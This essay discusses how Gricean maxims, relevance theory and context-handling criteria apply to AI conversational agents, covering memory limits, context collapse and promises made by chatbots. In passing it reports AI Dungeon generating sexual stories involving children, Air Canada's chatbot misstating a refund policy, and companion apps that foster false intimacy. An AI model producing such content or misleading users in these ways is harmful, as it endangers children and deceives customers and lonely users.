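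The example of an agent moderating an argument about a new bypass shows what civility adds to the maxims. If the agent reports that one resident has called another an idiot, the report may be true, relevant, brief and clear, but still make it harder for them to keep talking.

Storytelling relaxes most of these demands. An agent that invents an adventure need not match the facts, and it may express anger or make promises in character. But limits remain, and the game *AI Dungeon*, in which a language model continues the player's story, sometimes crossed them by generating sexual stories involving children.

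### Whether the maxims hold in every domain

Some theorists think Grice's maxims are the wrong principles to start from. Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed in the 1980s, replaces them all with a single principle of relevance. In their technical sense, a remark is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature repeats their example of a doctor who could tell a patient "You are ill", "You have the flu", or "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843". "You have the flu" is the most relevant because it tells the patient more than "You are ill" for about the same effort, while the arithmetic adds effort without telling her anything more.

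*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), a philosophical paper on language models, notes that the rational speech act model also reduces the maxims to a single principle, which balances the benefit of communicating against the effort.

Step 1 would then need rewording, but an agent would be no better off. Whether a remark improves a hearer's knowledge depends on what she already knows. The pupil may learn a lot from the coin example, but the statistician learns nothing from it. An agent that aimed only at relevance would still need to know which of them was asking. Critics also point out that nobody can measure relevance in this sense, since there is no unit of mental effort and no way to count improvements in knowledge.

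Other linguists want more principles. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, doubts that a single principle can explain all the inferences people draw, and proposes five. Four correspond to Grice's, and the fifth is social conformity, which means suiting what one says to the culture, the occasion and the person. She drops Grice's phrase "as is required" from her principle of informativeness because it makes the amount of information depend on relevance in a circular way. But she still describes contributions as normally "sufficiently truthful, relevant, informative, clear and socially appropriate", and "sufficiently" leaves as much to context as "required" did.

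The philosopher Wayne Davis, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that the maxims predict inferences hearers don't make and often fail to determine which ones they should make. The reasoning that leads from "Some athletes smoke" to "not all" would lead equally well to "not several" or "not 13%", but hearers conclude neither. A cooperative speaker who says "I ate some of the cookies" could mean that he left some, that he doesn't know whether he finished them, or, as an understatement, that he ate them all, so the hearer can't tell which he means just from knowing that he is cooperating.

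Davis attacks the maxims as an explanation of how hearers work out what speakers mean. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use them mainly as standards for what speakers should say, and a speaker should give enough information whether or not that standard explains any implicature. But an agent also has to interpret people, and an agent with only the maxims wouldn't know that "some" contrasts with "all" and not with "several". So Davis's objections support step 4 as it applies to interpretation.

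Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's creative domain is a harder case for step 1. When a player of an adventure game opens a chest, the agent may invent whatever it likes inside, so Quality seems not to apply. The other maxims still do, since the agent should keep its description relevant and reasonably short. Quality also applies again when the player asks how to save the game. Step 1 is therefore about right to claim only "some validity" for the maxims.

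### One rule applied differently, or different rules

A driving instructor might tell a learner to drive at a safe speed, which could mean 70 miles an hour on a clear motorway and 15 outside a school at home time. The rule stays the same and only its application varies. Perhaps the maxims are similar. Grice built this variation into the maxim of Quantity by asking speakers to give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require. Likewise, "at six o'clock" must be accurate enough for the purpose, whether it is the time of a dinner or a swimming final.

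Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the "content" of the maxims varies, which they explain as variation in what it means to satisfy them. This could mean that each domain has its own rules, or that the same rules require different things in different domains. The difference matters to developers. Separate rules would require someone to write a set for each domain and the agent to decide which set applies. With constant rules, one set is enough, and the effort should go into helping the agent find out who is asking and why.

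Whether the rules are constant across contexts or separate for each domain also affects how one can criticise an agent. If they are constant, a journal article with no references and a chat reply with forty have the same fault, because neither gives readers the support they need. If each domain has its own rules, one can say only that each text broke the rules of its domain.

Quantity, Relation and Manner seem better described as constant rules. Quality is harder to describe this way, because it has no clause about purposes and seems not to apply in a story. One could reply that a storyteller isn't asserting anything, so a rule against false assertions never applied. On that view the rule stays constant, but the agent has to recognise when a story is being told.

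Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that Quantity may be interpreted fairly uniformly across domains, while Quality depends much more on context. But the café example suggests that Quantity depends on context too, since the right amount of information for one customer was wrong for another.

The argument holds whichever view is right, because a learner who can't see the road can't choose a safe speed, however well she understands the rule.

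### Learning what context requires

Most people have never heard of Grice. They learned how much to say by talking to others and noticing when it went badly. A language model learns from many kinds of text, including journal articles, textbooks and chat, and can imitate each kind without being given rules for it. So step 4 may be true but not matter much, because an agent can learn how much to say from something other than the maxims.

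Some experimental evidence supports this. In the iced-tea study, an example answer brought GPT-3's replies much closer to people's than an explanation of what made an option relevant did. But GPT-4.1 didn't shorten its descriptions of familiar puzzle pieces, although it had presumably trained on many conversations in which people do.

When partners settle on a short name and keep using it, psychologists say they have formed a convention. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) asks whether chat models do this too. If they do, learning from the statistics of language and from feedback may be enough for this part of conversation. Otherwise, something deeper may be missing, such as an intention to communicate. The paper's full title adds "just not with each other" because models and people both form conventions, but mixed pairs of a model and a person don't.

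This fits neither possibility neatly. Models can evidently form conventions, but theirs aren't compatible with ours. The paper also describes an earlier study in which models that handle both images and text failed to form conventions until researchers trained them both to succeed and to keep their messages short. They then formed conventions with human listeners, so the obstacle was their earlier training goal. The same may be true of agents that list every drink in the café, since nobody has penalized them for length.

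Conclusions drawn from a few models may also not hold for all of them. *Pragmatics beyond humans* criticises a well-known 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that language models can't understand what speakers intend. They illustrated it with output from GPT-2, and their conclusion has much weaker support for later models. The same caution applies to the tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4.1.

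However well a model learns, it can't tell who is asking from the question "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?" alone. It can learn which kinds of people usually ask this and when it is worth checking. That may be all it needs, which makes step 3 too strong. An agent that gave a plain sentence followed by technical detail would serve both the pupil and the statistician reasonably well, without knowing which of them was asking.

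### Variation within a domain

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's discussion of science includes an example that counts against their conclusion. They consider a journal article with citations, an informal talk with hunches, and a school textbook, which may simplify and tell stories because it is meant to give non-experts a basic understanding. All three belong to the scientific domain, but they differ from each other at least as much as a textbook differs from a newspaper's guide to an election. So an agent told only to "follow the ideals for science" wouldn't know how to answer the p-value question, which is about science no matter who asks it.

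The same is true of accuracy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with AI* (2022), a short summary for DeepMind's website, says that a scientific agent should report that Proxima Centauri is the closest star to Earth only after checking the facts. The statement is strictly false, because the Sun is closer. Astronomers leave out "apart from the Sun" because their readers will supply it, but a nine-year-old who copied the sentence into a quiz could lose a mark. The agent therefore needs to know about its reader, as well as the astronomy, to judge whether the statement is accurate enough.

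Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept much of this. They say real uses involve further details, such as the audience, how well it knows the topic and who has power over whom. They also expect domains to mix. Political satire, for example, is both creative and political, and may work by deliberately breaking the rules of civility. They offer their three domains only as a first step.

Discursive ideals seem to have two uses. As guidance on applying the maxims, they are too coarse, and a sentence about the asker ("She is 14 and hasn't studied probability") would help an agent more. They are more useful for adding values that the maxims don't cover, such as civility and originality. Grice noted that speakers also follow other maxims, such as "Be polite", but he left them aside. One could also see the ideals as descriptions of common purposes, which an agent could combine with the cooperative principle.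 For example, an agent that knows the residents are trying to live together despite the bypass has a reason to leave out the word "idiot".

### Eleven criteria for handling context

Sterken and Kirkpatrick make the stronger claim that the way developers build current agents may limit how well any of them can handle context. They measure agents against the 11 criteria of their CONTEXT-ALIGN framework, which fall into four rough groups.

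| Group | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Keeping track | Interpret words such as "here", "he" and "tall" in context; manage common ground, and keep separate conversations apart; update the conversational scoreboard; follow the question under discussion; remember earlier conversations, within the limits of privacy |
| Understanding what people mean | Interpret and produce implicatures, requests and other non-literal or indirect language |
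| Repairing misunderstandings | Accept corrections without making the user repeat everything; notice breakdowns and ask about them; let users find out what it takes the context to be |
| Choosing suitable norms | Follow ethical principles without spoiling the conversation; recognise when contexts have become mixed up, and infer or ask which audience the user has in mind |

The idea of a conversational scoreboard comes from David Lewis, who compared conversation to baseball. A baseball scoreboard shows the runs, strikes and outs so far, which determine what can happen next. A conversational scoreboard records things such as what people have said and done, whom "he" refers to, and how precise they are being. If Alice says she saw John at the library and Bob replies that studying won't help him, the score includes the assumption that John was studying. Alice can remove it by saying that he was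 reading a novel.

These criteria describe abilities, so they don't require deciding which domain a conversation belongs to. But they are no more exact than the maxims. An agent has to manage common ground "adequately", and the criteria don't specify how much is adequate, or for whom.

The ethical criterion is also harder to apply than it looks. Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the example of a doctor who breaks the maxim of Quantity by withholding a terminal diagnosis out of compassion. They present this as a successful balance of ethical and conversational norms, but many doctors and patients would call it a serious wrong unless the patient had asked not to know.

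### Context collapse

One of the criteria concerns context collapse, which happens when audiences a speaker would normally address separately merge into one. The term comes from research on broadcasting and social media. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael spoke differently to Black and white audiences until radio and television began to carry his speeches to both. He could no longer adapt to each, and chose to keep the style he used with Black audiences. Someone who posts online for friends, parents and employers at once has a similar problem.

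Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that agents have similar problems. For example, a user of a support service reports a software bug and later asks about a bill, but the agent responds with steps for fixing the bug. Someone else asks for advice about a conflict at work without naming the industry, and the agent blends advice for offices, universities and gig workers. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also think developers give an agent one fixed personality that has to suit everybody.

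Calling all of these context collapse stretches the term. The support agent has misjudged what is relevant, but its user is one person with two questions, so no audiences have merged. The fixed personality is a closer parallel, because a developer who trains one agent for millions of users is addressing them all at once. Averaging raters' preferences has a similar effect, since it favours the plain answer even for the statistician.

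Some of the evidence that models have a rigid personality was weak from the start. Sterken and Kirkpatrick write that users can't persuade a model to be sarcastic without bypassing its safeguards. In August 2025, a few months after they completed the paper, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a choice of personalities that included a sarcastic "Cynic". Users can also already ask an agent what it thinks they are trying to achieve, one of the remedies the paper proposes. The agent's answer may not accurately describe what shaped its reply.

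### Remembering too much or too little

Their most specific argument concerns memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. If a conversation exceeds this limit, the earliest parts drop out. The model may then lose track of whom "he" refers to, or suggest a repair that conflicts with one it suggested an hour earlier.

An agent that remembers too little becomes incoherent. To prevent this, developers can summarise earlier turns, enlarge the context window, or store information elsewhere and retrieve it when needed. Summaries lose details, larger windows cost more, and retrieval works only if it finds the right information. Sterken and Kirkpatrick's main objection is that each of these remedies makes the agent retain more, and so makes context collapse, in which the agent mixes things up, more likely.

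The risk of forgetting has shrunk. The paper's example models are GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The original GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, or 32,000 in a larger version. Google offered a million in 2024, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1 in 2025. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Few ordinary chats will fill that, though a coding agent that reads files all day might. In 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, not just the facts it had saved.

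A larger context window doesn't remove the risk of mixing things up. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, although the conversations fit easily in the window. The models tended to guess at missing details early on and then stick to their first attempt, even once they had all the information.

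This suggests that reducing one risk need not increase the other. People remember a great deal about their friends without bringing up philosophy in the middle of a conversation about holidays. Unlike the support agent in the example, they can tell which memories bear on the present question. An agent with that ability could store everything safely. Sterken and Kirkpatrick partly accept this when they call for structure as well as memory. So the difficulty is mostly one of relevance, the notion Grice found hardest, and the size of the context window doesn't determine whether a model can learn to judge it.

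They are also unsure how strong a conclusion to draw. They say that current designs "may" impose fundamental limitations, and later that they are inclined to think these limitations are insurmountable in principle, "although they might not be". The evidence supports the weaker claim that agents have often handled context poorly.

### Whether an agent should follow human norms unchanged

Even an agent that handled context as well as people do might have reason to talk differently from them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the philosopher John Searle's division of utterances into five kinds, and think agents are well placed to produce only some of them.

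| Kind | Example | What makes it a good one | Difficulty for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "It's raining" | It is true | No special difficulty |
| Directive | "Seek out therapy" | It serves an end the listener has reason to pursue | It has to know what the listener needs |
| Expressive | "I'm so angry right now" | The speaker feels that way | It may have no feelings |
| Performative | "I declare war" | The speaker has the authority | It usually has none |
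| Commissive | "I promise to help" | The speaker does it | It may forget, or be unable to act |

They make exceptions for an agent that expresses feelings or makes promises as part of a story, and for a therapy agent that says "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and she understands what kind of thing she is talking to. In *LCAM*, a conceptual framework for diagnosing failures in conversational AI, Reani and Tian (2026) list false intimacy and inappropriate trust among the harms that can arise from how a system talks, even if its answers are correct. Simulated empathy is one of the behaviours they want developers to examine.

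Human norms of brevity may not suit agents either. In the puzzle study, people accepted fewer of GPT-4.1's wrong placements when its message also described exactly which piece it had chosen. Between people who know each other's habits, that description might seem tedious. The same may be true of norms of tact. Most people think it is kind to say they love a friend's disappointing present, but under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid even white lies. Because an agent talks to so many people, a habit of telling such lies could make its praise worthless to all of them.

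The doubts about promises are partly out of date. An agent with memory and access to tools can keep some promises, such as to run the tests overnight and report the results. An agent that says "I'll keep an eye on it" with no means of doing so still misleads the user, and the maxim of Quality is enough to explain why that is wrong.

It is harder to say who is responsible when an agent breaks a promise. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that statements, promises and orders always create commitments towards a particular person, and that chatbots therefore open a new kind of gap in responsibility. The law can sometimes fill this gap. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested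 to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 the tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded Moffatt about C$800. It is less clear what anyone would owe a lonely user if a companion app broke its promise always to be there.
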